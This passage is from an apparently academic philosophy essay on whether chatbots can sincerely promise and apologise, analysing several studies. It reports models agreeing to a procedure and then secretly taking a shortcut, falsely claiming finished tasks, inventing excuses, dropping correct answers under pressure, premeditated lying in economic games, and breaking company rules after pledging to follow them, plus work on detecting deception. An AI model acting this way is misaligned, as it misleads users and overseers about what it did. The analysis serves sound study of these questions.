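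### Answering a challenge

Models do better at giving reasons. As Williams and Bayne point out, advanced chatbots usually defend a claim when someone questions it, explain why they made it, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and withdraw it if it turns out to be unsupported. Commitment theorists expect the same of someone who asserts something.

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports an exchange from November 2024 in which a user asked a chatbot running Meta's Llama model for links to its sources. The chatbot said it couldn't provide any. Asked why, it replied that links might violate copyright or look like endorsements. When the user objected that this made no sense, the chatbot said that its training data contained no links, that it had instructions not to give any, and that it shouldn't have brought up copyright.

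The model withdrew a bad excuse, which some people fail to do. But it also wrote that it had no insight into the reasons for the policy, so it had apparently made up the excuse, and its second explanation may have had no better basis. Someone who answers for a claim has to give their actual reasons, and a model can generate a plausible reason even if it had none.

Withdrawing a claim doesn't always show responsibility, either. The models that Chen and colleagues studied sometimes gave up correct answers when a user merely expressed doubt. A speaker who retracts everything under pressure isn't answering for any claim, because that requires telling a good objection from a bad one.

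In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes being responsive to norms from owning them. A model is responsive if it adjusts and repairs what it says in ways that keep a conversation on track. To own the norms, it would have to treat its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. Leighton thinks models are responsive, and that this is enough for them to take part in language, but that they aren't responsible for what they say.

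In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) goes further and argues that no improvement in a model's abilities could make it responsible. On this view, undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop accepting your word. Someone could study company law for years without being a director, because that takes an appointment. Likewise, no test of a model's abilities would show that it has undertaken a commitment. In conversations with models, people do all the judging and bear all the responsibility.

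Fenoglio is right that being able to keep a commitment isn't the same as having the standing to make one, but the two are connected. Parents start holding children to their promises as the children become able to keep them, and people would rarely accept promises from a child who soon forgot them. If models reliably kept their word, people would have a reason to give them some standing. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could do so.

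### Lasting until someone asks

A person who promises something on Monday can still be asked about it on Friday. With a language model, it is less clear what lasts long enough to be asked. A conversation may end within minutes, and unless the system stores something from it, the next one starts with no record of what the model agreed to. The trained model lasts longer, but it runs in many conversations at once and has probably said "I agree" to both sides of most arguments. The assistant character might last longest, since a developer can train successive models to play it.

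Commitments can also get lost within a single conversation. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in a workplace chat. In each scripted episode, the assistant promises one member of the team to do something later, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. Other messages follow before one announces that the agenda is final. The researchers wrote the promise so that it would be the same every time.

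Llama-3.1-8B failed to carry out the promise in 64% of runs where nobody had cancelled it, and Qwen3.8-27B failed in 31%. Some of these failures were reasonable, because one of the requests left out the text that the assistant was supposed to post. In other episodes, the person who had asked for the room cancelled the request. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged this ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday") but often booked the room anyway a few turns later. It carried out the promise in 69% of runs where that person had directly cancelled it.

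Wei and colleagues then had the models keep a ledger of their commitments. Four of the five models that did so stopped carrying out promises that the other person had cancelled. People also rely on notes to keep track of their obligations, so a model's use of a ledger is no reason to doubt its commitments. A ledger that lasted from one conversation to the next would let a model recognise its earlier commitments and give users a record to cite when they complained.

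Memory would not change Butlin and Viebahn's verdict. It would make a model more sensitive to its credibility. A model with stored notes can learn that a particular user caught it in a mistake last week, and can be more careful with that user without being retrained. But memory doesn't make losing credibility bad for the model, just as storing a record of its errors wouldn't make it bad for a thermometer.

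Persistent agents are a harder case. Suppose an agent works for weeks towards a goal, and its deployer takes away some of its tools because users no longer trust the agent. It is now less likely to reach its goal. If having a goal is enough for having an interest, losing credibility has set back one of the agent's interests, and Butlin and Viebahn's reason for excluding models doesn't apply to it. If an interest requires consciousness or caring, we don't know whether the agent has lost anything.

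Retraining is less like a sanction than it looks. Developers do retrain models in response to complaints, but changing a model's weights is closer to recalibrating a thermometer than to giving someone a reason to do better. Heavy retraining may also leave nobody to blame. If a developer replaces the model after the fifty-files exchange, the new version can apologize for the twenty unopened files, but only as one person can apologize for what another did.

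The conclusion still holds for ordinary chatbots, even those with memory. Whether it holds for agents with lasting goals depends on what interests are, which nobody has settled.

### Obligations that nobody holds

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that chatbots already make some promises that create obligations neither the chatbot nor anyone else can have.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias drew attention to responsibility gaps, which arise when a machine that learns causes harm that nobody could have predicted or controlled. In one of his examples, an elevator that has learned to reduce waiting times leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Critics reply that this is just an accident, and that accidents needn't be anyone's responsibility.

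Löhr thinks this reply doesn't work for speech. If I promise to mow your lawn, I owe it to you in particular, and if I don't do it, you can complain in a way that a stranger can't. A promise makes no sense without someone who owes and someone who is owed, so we can't treat a broken promise as an event that nobody is responsible for.

Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that takes about a year to adapt to its owner. Alexa promises to buy a new product as soon as it comes out, and doesn't. The owner wants to know why, but Amazon can only confirm that the program is working properly. Amazon had warned in the manual that Alexa would make mistakes while learning. Alexa doesn't seem able to owe anyone an explanation either. The owner therefore has a claim but nobody to make it against.

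Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility so that some chatbots can have it, or deny that chatbots speak at all. The second option would leave us with no words for what they are doing, since "promise", "say" and "order" all imply that someone is responsible. Löhr finds the first option more attractive.

The second option isn't as bad as Löhr suggests. We can already describe words that fail to do what they seem to do. If Tom mumbles a promise in his sleep, Priya can say that he uttered the words and that she relied on them, but that he never promised. An obligation also needs a debtor, just as a loan needs a borrower. If there is no debtor, it seems more accurate to say that no obligation came into existence than that there is one which nobody has. The owner may still have a complaint, but it would be against whoever led them to expect something, for having done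 so.

Broadening the notion of responsibility wouldn't help the owner much by itself. In another of Löhr's cases, the owner asks Alexa to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food. If we decide that Alexa is responsible, the owner can rightly blame it but still doesn't have a hot meal.

### Speaking for the company

Many philosophers attribute the commitment to a person or a company instead. They treat a chatbot's output as proxy speech, which is speech produced by one party that counts as the act of another. Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for flour. The father is responsible for what she says there. Green and Michel apply the same idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The fines are the department's own because the department takes responsibility for them.

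Löhr accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Alexa and gets socks, Amazon owes them chocolate. Alexa is only a talking version of the "order" button on a website. Löhr thinks the view fails when the chatbot says things that Amazon does not control and cannot explain, such as its promise to turn on the oven.

But a company can be bound by promises it didn't control. If a shop assistant promises a customer delivery by Friday, the shop may well owe it, even if the manager didn't know about the promise and wouldn't have approved it. That depends on whether the shop put the assistant in a position to make that kind of promise. Löhr's argument is also weaker for a model that doesn't keep learning after its release, because its developer can test the same model that customers will use.

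Williams and Bayne raise two other problems. First, there is often no obvious person or company that a general-purpose chatbot speaks for. The police department has endorsed its system's fines in advance, but nobody at an AI company has endorsed every answer its chatbot gives about subtraction. Second, following Butlin and Viebahn, they distinguish two kinds of proxy. Some proxies read out a script, so the words are someone else's. Others, like a spokesperson with some freedom, decide what to say on the other party's behalf, and so make claims of their own about what that party thinks. Chatbots do far more than read out scripts, but if they are like spokespeople, we again have to ask whether they can make claims of their own.

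The second problem is less serious for undertakings than for assertions. A company only needs to have arranged for its chatbot's "Agreed" to count as its own, as it does with an automatic checkout. The chatbot doesn't need views about what the company thinks. But the arrangement is essential. Tang and colleagues treat "A colleague will call you back" as an empty promise if the model has no way to pass the task to a colleague, because one party can't commit another just by saying so.

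The proxy view has a limit that more authorisation wouldn't remove. In the offer exchange, the deployer makes an offer and the model replies, "I accept." If the model were speaking for the deployer, the deployer would have accepted its own offer, and nobody can make an agreement with themselves. The model would have to be speaking for another party, such as the company that trained it, or for itself.

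### Not quite speakers

Williams and Bayne think that the debate has offered too few options. A toddler who is asked what she did today may say "Zoo!" This is something like asserting that she went to the zoo, but she only half understands the words, has a shaky grasp of what her listener knows, and doesn't worry about her reputation. They call this *proto-assertion*, and think that chatbots do it too, with a different mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Chatbots meet some of the requirements for assertion partly and others hardly at all. On this view, a chatbot is a partial speaker because people can track its credibility and it responds, even if losing credibility has no consequences for it.

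Green and Michel deny that something can be a speech act to some degree. In their view, bets and promises are all or nothing. This seems right about some things, since a person either owes five pounds or doesn't. But a commitment involves several responsibilities, and a party could have some without the others. If a toddler says there is a dinosaur in the garden, it is fair to ask her to show us, but it would be silly to resent her when there isn't one. Calling chatbots proto-speakers is useful if we also say which responsibilities they have. For instance, a model might be able to explain and correct its claims without being an appropriate target for blame.

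Others deny that chatbots assert anything. According to Williams and Bayne, Reto Gubelmann argues that chatbots lack the intentions that assertion requires and stresses that they have no interests of their own. Williams and Bayne reply that models may have states that work somewhat like intentions. In one line of research, a pattern of activations called a function vector represents a task, such as translating English into Spanish, and researchers can start or interrupt the task by changing the pattern. Williams and Bayne also object that flat denials like Gubelmann's don't explain why chatbots seem so much like speakers.

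In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari argues that current language models can't assert anything. On this account, a cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. Anyone who receives this respect in a joint activity ought to return it, and someone who doesn't is "mooching". Almotahari holds that we don't owe language models this respect, and infers that they don't have it for us and so aren't cooperative speakers. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that cooperative speakers do.

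Someone who thinks that models do weigh their users' goals could reverse this argument and conclude that we owe them some consideration in return. This would be a modest obligation, because the respect in question only involves taking account of the other party's goal in the conversation. If a model's goal is to help, a user might show it enough respect by saying clearly what they want. Almotahari could reply that models don't really deliberate or care about getting things right, but the argument would then depend on that claim about models, and the point about reciprocity would add little.

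Almotahari also uses "assertion" for a particular, ideal way of passing on knowledge. A model that didn't assert in this sense could still do something else by saying "I agree", and the argument doesn't directly concern undertakings like the one in the fifty-files exchange.

### What a chatbot's apology lacks

Apologies are a good test of whether a speaker can take responsibility, because that is their main purpose. Chatbots apologise often. In October 2024, Magnus and colleagues began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by telling it that a wrong answer it gave them the other day had cost them $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been, and said it wanted to help make things right.

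Magnus and colleagues compare such replies with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Smith lists twelve features of it, including acknowledging the facts, having the standing to accept blame, feeling regret, and committing to make amends and not repeat the wrong. A recorded message that apologises for keeping you on hold is at the other extreme.

Copilot's apology has few of the features Smith lists. Copilot accepted the blame for an answer that it couldn't identify, on the word of someone it had no reason to believe. A commitment to reform would also be difficult for it to keep, because a model whose weights stay the same will tend to make the same mistake with the next user. Stored notes might stop it from repeating the mistake with the current user. But Smith's list describes an ideal that plenty of real apologies fall short of, so these gaps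 don't show that chatbots can't apologise at all.

Magnus and colleagues give several arguments for that stronger conclusion. Apologising, like giving a verdict in court, takes the right social standing, which a chatbot could lack even if it had beliefs. Accepting an apology also presupposes that whoever apologised is accountable and can credibly commit to doing better, and Magnus and colleagues deny that chatbots are moral agents of that kind. They also argue that an apology requires first-person beliefs, such as the belief that *I* did this, and that chatbots say "I" only because their training data is full of people saying it. But children also learn the word from people who use it to talk about themselves, and they still come to use it correctly, so this last argument isn't convincing without some independent reason to think that models can't do the same.

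They also reject the defence that users could treat chatbot apologies as a useful pretence. Some philosophers think users only make believe that chatbots assert things, much as someone can use "Orion's belt" to point out some stars without believing in a hunter in the sky. This pretence is useful because it directs our attention to the world. According to Magnus and colleagues, pretending that a chatbot is sorry has no such use, since we learn only about an imaginary character. They make an exception for a chatbot that apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it hadn't made one, because users could learn something from its apologies.

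An apology of that sort would work as an error report, and an honest one is part of what a debtor owes after failing. The model in the fifty-files exchange could say that it stopped at thirty and then open the other twenty. But if the user had lost $130 in the meantime, only a person or an organisation could repay them, because the model has no money.

### Meaning to be bound, and being ready to answer

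On the version of the commitment account derived from Owens, a model's "Agreed" is sincere if the model means to be bound. It must therefore intend to *owe* the user fifty opened files, not just intend to open them. A function vector that kept a model opening files would at best resemble the intention to open them.

If a model meant to commit itself to a particular person, we would expect it to treat that person as the one who can release it. Wei and colleagues found that most models don't do this unprompted. When a colleague with no authority over the promise told the assistant to drop it, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83%. In another version, the person who had received the promise cancelled it, and a colleague then said to go ahead after all. Five of the six models went ahead in at least two-thirds of runs. They treated the promise as an instruction that the latest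 speaker could change, not as something they owed to anyone.

When given a paragraph of policy explaining who could cancel a request, gpt-6.1-sol almost never dropped a promise because someone without that authority told it to. This shows that it can follow the rule, but it may have treated the policy as just another instruction, so the result isn't good evidence that it meant to take on an obligation. At present there is little reason to think that models mean to be bound. Even if a model did, that wouldn't be enough to bind it, just as a child who sincerely signs a mortgage doesn't owe the bank money.

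Models have a better chance of meeting the other version, which requires a speaker to be ready to answer for what they said. In the fifty-files exchange, we can test a model's readiness by giving it the same task many times, making some of the files hard to open, and checking whether it tells the user when it stops early. In the subtraction exchange, the user can ask for the working. A model that gives a false proof that 18 minus 12 is 5 wasn't ready to answer for its agreement. One that checks and withdraws its agreement has done better, but only if it would also stand by a correct answer when the user objects for no reason.

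The readiness version also requires a speaker to accept criticism, which a model may be able to do only in words. If nothing is bad for it, it can admit a mistake and correct it, but it can't mind having made it. A user who wants the files opened and an honest account of any problems can still get both from such a model, but one who wants a speaker who stands behind the words, as Moran's hearers do, will get only part of what they want.

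A model can be ready to answer without having the standing to owe anything, just as a neighbour can be ready to water your plants without having promised to. Readiness also concerns only the time of speaking. Suppose the model in the offer exchange is ready to report every fault when it says "I accept", and a week later the deployer replaces it with a version that reports nothing. The acceptance was still sincere, but the deployer no longer has the model that was ready to keep it.

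## What models do after they agree

In 2026, several research teams checked whether language models do what they agreed to do, and most found that the models often don't. If a model agrees to open fifty files and the log shows that it opened only thirty, it has broken its agreement. But the log alone isn't enough to determine whether the model was sincere when it agreed.

### What a broken promise is evidence of

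Suppose Ben agrees to collect Ana from the airport and means it, but forgets. Ana is left at the kerb, just as she would be if he had never intended to come, and she can't tell which happened from what she sees there.

The missed pickup is still some evidence of insincerity, because insincere people break their word more often. How strong it is depends on a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{insincere} \mid \text{breach})}{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{breach})} = \frac{P(\text{insincere})}{P(\text{sincere})} \times \frac{P(\text{breach} \mid \text{insincere})}{P(\text{breach} \mid \text{sincere})}$$

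If insincere friends miss a promised pickup nine times in ten and sincere friends miss one in ten, a missed pickup multiplies the odds of insincerity by nine. If sincere friends were so forgetful that they missed half their pickups, it would multiply those odds by only 1.8.

We therefore need to know how often a model drops a promise when it has nothing to gain by doing so. In the scripted workplace chats that Wei and colleagues used, gpt-6-luna dropped 36% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, and gpt-6.1-sol dropped 17%. One of the six requests, the one with the missing text, could account for all of gpt-6.1-sol's figure. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B each dropped 8%. Wei and colleagues call this forgetting and subtract it as a baseline before they blame a model for anything else.

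Habermas's test of later conduct requires observing the model on many occasions for the same reason. A more direct test would measure what the model planned, or what its activations encoded, when it agreed.

### Fifty files and a shortcut

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports an experiment much like the fifty-files exchange. Six models were each given fifty files to check and two tools, one that opened a single file and one that handled the whole batch in one call. Each model did the task ten times under each of four framings, while a log recorded its tool calls. Under the default framing, no model opened files individually in any of the sixty sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions under that framing but took the shortcut each time.

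Shin gives no such breakdown for the other five models, only a combined agreement rate of at least 90% for all six. That is at least 54 of 60 sessions, so the other five must have agreed in at least 44 of their 50.

Compliance changed a great deal with the framing. The table gives the percentage of files that each model opened individually:

| Framing | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 24B |
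|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **"As a senior auditor"** | 31 | 60 | 62 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| **"Deadline tomorrow"** | 100 | 70 | 48 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| **"Do NOT batch read"** | 100 | 93 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Shin describes the default framing only as "check these files". If that was the whole request, the user hadn't specified a method, and a batch call was a reasonable choice. The prompt probably did include the file-by-file instruction, since the models agreed to it in their replies. If so, it is odd that adding a deadline, which is a reason to hurry, made Claude Sonnet 4 go from opening none of the files individually to opening all of them. The headline figure of 0% depends on whether the prompt included that instruction, so it deserves less weight than the comparisons between conditions.

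In one of those comparisons, Shin removed the batch tools and retested three of the models. Average compliance rose from 0% to 74.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini at 100% and Llama 3.3 at 24%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini could therefore do what they had agreed to do, but didn't when the batch tools gave them a quicker way. In another experiment, a single mid-session correction fixed the behavior in all thirty default sessions.

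Models also complied more when the procedure left a trace in their answers. When the user asked them to report on each file before opening the next, average compliance was 63%. When they were asked to record a reason for every decision, it was 97%. But when they had to mask personal data before analysing it, they complied only 4% of the time, even though they had no batch tool for this task. Shin's explanation is that training rewards text that people like, regardless of the steps behind it.

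Under the expressive account, these results make it hard to believe that Claude Sonnet 4 had a firm intention to open each file. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the model took the shortcut right after the promise every time. We would draw the same conclusion about a person who said ten times that they were walking to work and took the bus each time. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model lacked the intention from the start, dropped it on reaching the batch tool, or took "check each file" to include checking them all at once. In the last case, the model would have misunderstood what it was agreeing to, which isn't insincerity.

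The readiness version of the commitment account gives a more mixed result. A speaker who is ready to do what they said doesn't need the alternative taken away first, so the default sessions count against the models. The thirty successful corrections count somewhat in their favour, because the models did the work once the user held them to it. But a user who doesn't see the log won't know there is anything to correct. The experiment provides no evidence about whether the models meant to be bound.

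All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and it would be a mistake to assume that current ones behave the same way.

### Is the shortcut undetectable?

Shin also offers a theorem, which is supposed to show that nobody can detect the shortcut from the model's text alone, now or in the future. Let *Y* be the text and let *B* be 1 if the model followed the procedure and 0 if it didn't. The theorem is about the difference between what the model did and the best prediction from its text:

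$$D = B - \mathbb{E}[B \mid Y]$$

The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that no analysis of a text can extract information the text doesn't contain. Shin concludes that no reader, human or machine, can learn anything about *D* from *Y*.

That is much weaker than it sounds, because *D* is defined as what remains after the reader has made the best possible use of the text. Suppose that 90% of the replies with a detailed comment on each file come from sessions in which the model opened every file, and that only 10% of the vaguer replies do. A reader who trusts the detailed replies and distrusts the vague ones will be right 90% of the time. The theorem is consistent with this, because it implies only that the reader can't do better than the text allows.

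The proof also assumes that *D* is statistically independent of *Y*. This is false in the example, where *D* is 0.1 or −0.9 after a detailed reply and 0.9 or −0.1 after a vague one. When the outcome is yes or no, the assumption holds only if the text reveals nothing about what the model did, or reveals it completely. So anyone using the theorem to show that text is uninformative must first assume that it is uninformative.

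Shin's own data suggest that the text does contain some information. Nine people sorted replies into three categories without seeing the logs. Their majority verdict identified none of the fifteen compliant sessions, whereas random guessing should have found about five. This looks more like a shared habit of distrust than a lack of clues. In preliminary tests, language models given the same task were right 40% to 53% of the time, against 33% for guessing.

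A model that writes "I'll open each one in turn" may then make fifty separate calls or a single batch call. The log shows which it did, but the reply may not, so a user who cares about the procedure has reason to ask for the log.

### Announcements that someone else wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses six games from economics to test whether models keep public promises when they could earn more by breaking them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, each player decides whether to volunteer. Volunteers get nothing. The other players get $1 each if someone volunteers and lose $5 each if nobody does. A model might be told that it and another player have both announced they will volunteer. If the other player does volunteer, the model earns $1 by breaking its promise, and the group still has a volunteer.

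In groups of three to five players, nine models departed from their announcements in an average of 56.6% of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched that average, while GPT-5 did so in 63.9% and Gemini 3 Flash in 68.2%. When a deviation would help them without hurting the group, the models took it 72.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% when it would help them at the group's expense.

However, the models hadn't announced anything. The researchers assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations. Each prompt contained the words "You publicly announced", followed by an action, and an instruction for the model to maximise its payout. Suppose Priya's brother tells Tom that Tom promised to have lunch with her, but Tom doesn't remember promising and stays at home. Tom may be rude, but this doesn't show whether he makes promises sincerely.

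Neither account of sincerity therefore applies to the 56.6%, because somebody else wrote the model's line. The expressive account requires a state that the model had when it spoke, and both versions of the commitment account require an attitude towards a responsibility that it took on. Shi and colleagues suggest that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own too. That doesn't follow, because people often feel bound by their own word in a way that they don't by words others attribute to them.

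The experiment does offer evidence on whether a recorded promise guides a model. In the fifty-files exchange, "Agreed" stays in the conversation and might keep the model working on its task. In these games, a similar record had only a weak effect on what models did, at least when it competed with an instruction to maximise payout. The strength of this effect is hard to judge because the experiment covered every combination of announcements. A model that ignored its own announcement would therefore still contradict it in roughly half of the scenarios with two options, and in more of those with six.

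Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. For most models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no recognition that the model was going back on an announcement. They take this as a sign that the models were pursuing payoffs unreflectively more than deliberately deceiving, which seems plausible. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have registered the inconsistency without mentioning it.

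### Plans written before the announcement

Three months later, much the same team let the models write their own announcements. In the experiment that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, describe, five players wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, and then acted. They did this for ten rounds, seeing the results after each one. The private plan is what makes the study valuable here, because it separates insincerity from breach:

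| | Acts as announced | Acts differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Announcement matches plan** | Sincere, and kept | Breach without insincerity, like Ben forgetting the airport |
| **Announcement contradicts plan** | Insincere, but kept, like Tom lying and then turning up because he is hungry | Insincere, and broken |

The researchers computed how many of the broken announcements had already contradicted the plan:

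$$\text{premeditation rate} = \frac{\text{broken announcements that contradicted the plan}}{\text{all broken announcements}}$$

In the games where models broke their announcements most, over 90% of the broken announcements had contradicted the model's plan. GPT-5.2 went back on 96.7% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill equally and so have a reason to order the expensive dish. It had planned nearly all of these reversals beforehand. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, by contrast, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements had contradicted its plan. It had usually planned to do what it announced and then done something else. Counting only broken announcements would not distinguish these two faults.

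No model was equally honest in every situation. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all thousand of its announcements in one game but broke 61.9% in another. In the Diner's Dilemma, it broke all of its announcements in the first round but only 6% in the second, after seeing the first round's outcome.

This is better evidence about the expressive account than the log of a broken promise, since the models chose their own words and the plan came first. But it depends on treating the written plan as a guide to what the model intended. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the plan is also text the model produced, and they describe the rate as self-reported. The prompt also had the models state the intended action and the planned announcement as separate items, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The evidence is somewhat stronger on Michael Ridge's version of the account, in which sincerity depends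 on what the speaker thinks it intends, because a private plan is a fairly natural record of that.

On the commitment account, it matters whether these announcements committed anybody. When Llama-4-Maverick played the Diner's Dilemma, it announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one 98.4% of the time, which left all five diners better off. The other diners had no claim to an expensive order, since it would have raised their own bills. The announcement was insincere, if the plan is to be believed, but it wasn't a promise. The rules also didn't penalize changing course, as in a card game where everyone expects bluffing.

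When the researchers mixed different models in one group, some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff differences appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A commitment requires some shared understanding of what the words entitle others to demand, which these groups lacked.

A reported gap between a model's words and actions can also come from a mistake in how researchers extract its decision from the text. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had models play poker and compared the decision each one stated with the move it made. A program that searched the free text for phrases like "should raise" found a mismatch in 26.4% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but it had often picked out a move that the model mentioned and then rejected. When the models instead stated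 their decision on a labelled line, the mismatches fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. These low rates also show that models reliably act on a decision they have just stated when nothing pushes them to do otherwise.

A model's activations might offer a check on its written plans. *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports attempts to predict, partway through a model's reasoning, whether it was about to settle on a deceptive course. The paper calls this "deceptive commitment", but it doesn't mean commitment in the sense of an obligation to someone. On kinds of situation that the classifier hadn't seen in training, raw activations gave AUROC scores of 0.645 to 0.714, where guessing gives 0.5. Activations therefore carry some signal before the model finishes its answer, but far too little to label a particular promise insincere.

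Better classifiers may not be enough. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that a detector needs some internal mechanism that operates consistently whenever a model deceives, and that nobody knows yet whether models have one. The paper's hard case is a hypothetical model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Such a model could output "Agreed" and then do something else, with no intention inside it for a detector to find.

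### "I'll remind you tomorrow"

Language models sometimes make promises they have no way to keep, which Tang and colleagues call empty commitments. For example, a chatbot that runs only when a user writes to it can't send a promised reminder at nine the next morning. Unlike a breach, an empty commitment is identifiable as soon as the model makes it, because an observer can compare the promise with the tools and permissions that the deployer has provided.

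Four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters received 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning". They had no tools and no information about when they would run, and they failed in 45.9% of replies. In 37.2% they promised something they couldn't do, and in 8.7% they claimed to have done it already ("Done! I've set a reminder"). GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%. It usually said it couldn't do what the user wanted.

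GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the replies, including its own, so the comparison may be biased. It overcounted failures by the open-weight models. When the researchers compared its labels with those of human annotators, some of the "empty promises" were clarifying questions or polite refusals. Counting every such disagreement in the models' favour still leaves a failure rate of at least 31.5%. The results also depend on the choice of requests. More than half came from templates that the researchers wrote, and models failed on about a quarter of the real commands to voice assistants.

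These empty promises are not necessarily insincere. A person can honestly intend something impossible, as when someone promises to lend a car without knowing that a thief took it an hour ago. In one experiment, the researchers added a few plain facts to the instructions, including "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends," and the failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. Many of the original promises therefore seem to have come from a false picture of the model's situation, and to that extent they resemble Catriona's remark about the snow.

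The remaining promises are harder to excuse. Marsili's mechanic had at least a small chance of finishing the car, but these promises came from a model that had just read that it can't act tomorrow. If the model understood what it had read, its promise is insincere on Marsili's account. It may instead have failed to connect what it read with what it promised, as often happens with small models. The false reports of finished work raise a similar doubt. "Done!" asserts that the model did something a moment ago, and the conversation shows that it did nothing. That could be a lie, or it could be closer to Petra's cry about the bear, words with no view behind them.

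Empty promises also show that the readiness version of the commitment account is ambiguous. If being ready to keep a promise means being *able* to keep it, the owner of the stolen car was insincere, which is plainly wrong. Readiness has to mean being willing to do one's part and to say so if that proves impossible. The benchmark can't test a model for this because it covers only a single turn, and the user would have to come back the next day and ask what happened to the reminder.

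When a model does have a scheduling tool, using it is close to a visible sign of intention. A model that says "I'll remind you at nine" and sets the reminder in the same turn has arranged for its words to come true, like Pruss's forgetful promiser with his signed note. Excluding replies in which the model was mainly waiting for more details, 7.6% of the open-weight models' promises that needed a scheduling call had none. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figure was 1.2%. A missing call doesn't prove that the model lacked the intention, but a model that stops running between messages can't carry out the intention without the call.

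### Agreeing every time

Broken promises were much rarer in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026). The study tested whether a workplace assistant stays the same when its operator replaces the underlying model but keeps its written persona, memories and rules. It covered 5,760 runs with GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

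Each run began with a question about how the assistant would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to ignore it. The assistant then faced such a conflict, chose from a list of options, and responded to someone who challenged its choice. Another model rated the opening answer from 1 (no commitment to the rules) to 5 (absolute commitment). Every opening answer scored 4 or 5. With the usual persona and memories, GLM still ended up breaking the rules in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%.

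The three models always declared strong commitment, so an operator who checked them by asking would have passed them all, and the declarations did not help predict which runs would end in a violation. The researchers recognise that their measure of the gap between saying and doing is therefore just the violation rate.

A person who keeps to a policy at least 94% of the time under pressure to drop it would normally count as having meant it. The expressive account can likewise treat the models' record as moderate evidence of an intention that usually holds. But the assistant could also see the rules throughout, and every run included the opening question, so these data can't show whether a model that had never declared its commitment would have behaved any worse. If it wouldn't have, the declaration may have expressed nothing that guided the later choice.

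On the readiness version, the final challenge is the informative part of the test. The models mostly kept a correct choice when someone argued with them, unlike the models that gave up right answers when asked "Are you sure?" The test could have been harder, since the assistant picked from listed options and never had to explain a violation afterwards.

Replacing the model changed the compliance rate for some pairs. Gemma complied 3.3 percentage points more often than GLM and 2.5 points more often than DeepSeek, while the difference between GLM and DeepSeek was within the noise. The same persona and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 points but had no measurable effect on the other two. Kang and colleagues didn't test the case that would trouble a user most, in which one model makes a commitment and its replacement has to keep it. In every run, the same model made the declaration and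 faced the pressure.

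## Why an insincere promise binds a person

Tom tells Priya "I promise to come to lunch" and doesn't come. When she complains, he might reply that he only said the words and never promised in his heart. Most people would find this reply outrageous, though it isn't obvious what is wrong with it. His reply would be reasonable if promising were an inward act that the words merely announced.

Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, prefers the plain saying that "our word is our bond" to the view that a promise is an inward, spiritual act. He grants that the inward view seems to take promising seriously, but objects that it gives an excuse to the bigamist who didn't mean his "I do" and to the gambler who doesn't want to pay. He takes the classic version of this excuse from Euripides. Hippolytus swears to keep a secret before he knows what it is, and when he hears it he protests that his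 tongue swore but his heart did not. In the play he keeps the oath anyway and dies as a result.

Austin also looks at how we describe insincere promises. If someone promises with no intention of keeping the promise, we say that they promised in bad faith. We don't call the promise void, as we would call a wedding void if the groom was already married. We may call it a "false promise", but it is still a promise, just as a false move is still a move. In Austin's terms, Tom's promise is an abuse, not a misfire.

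This is good evidence that Tom made a promise. It doesn't explain why he has to keep it.

### Searle's conditions and his amendment

In the 1960s, John Searle tried to list everything that has to be in place for someone to promise sincerely. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, sets out the nine conditions. If Ben promises Ana a lift, they come to this:

1. Ben and Ana can speak to and understand each other in the normal way.
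2. Ben's words express a definite content.
3. That content is a future action of Ben's own.
4. Ana would rather have the lift than not, and Ben believes this.
5. It isn't obvious to both of them that Ben would drive her anyway.
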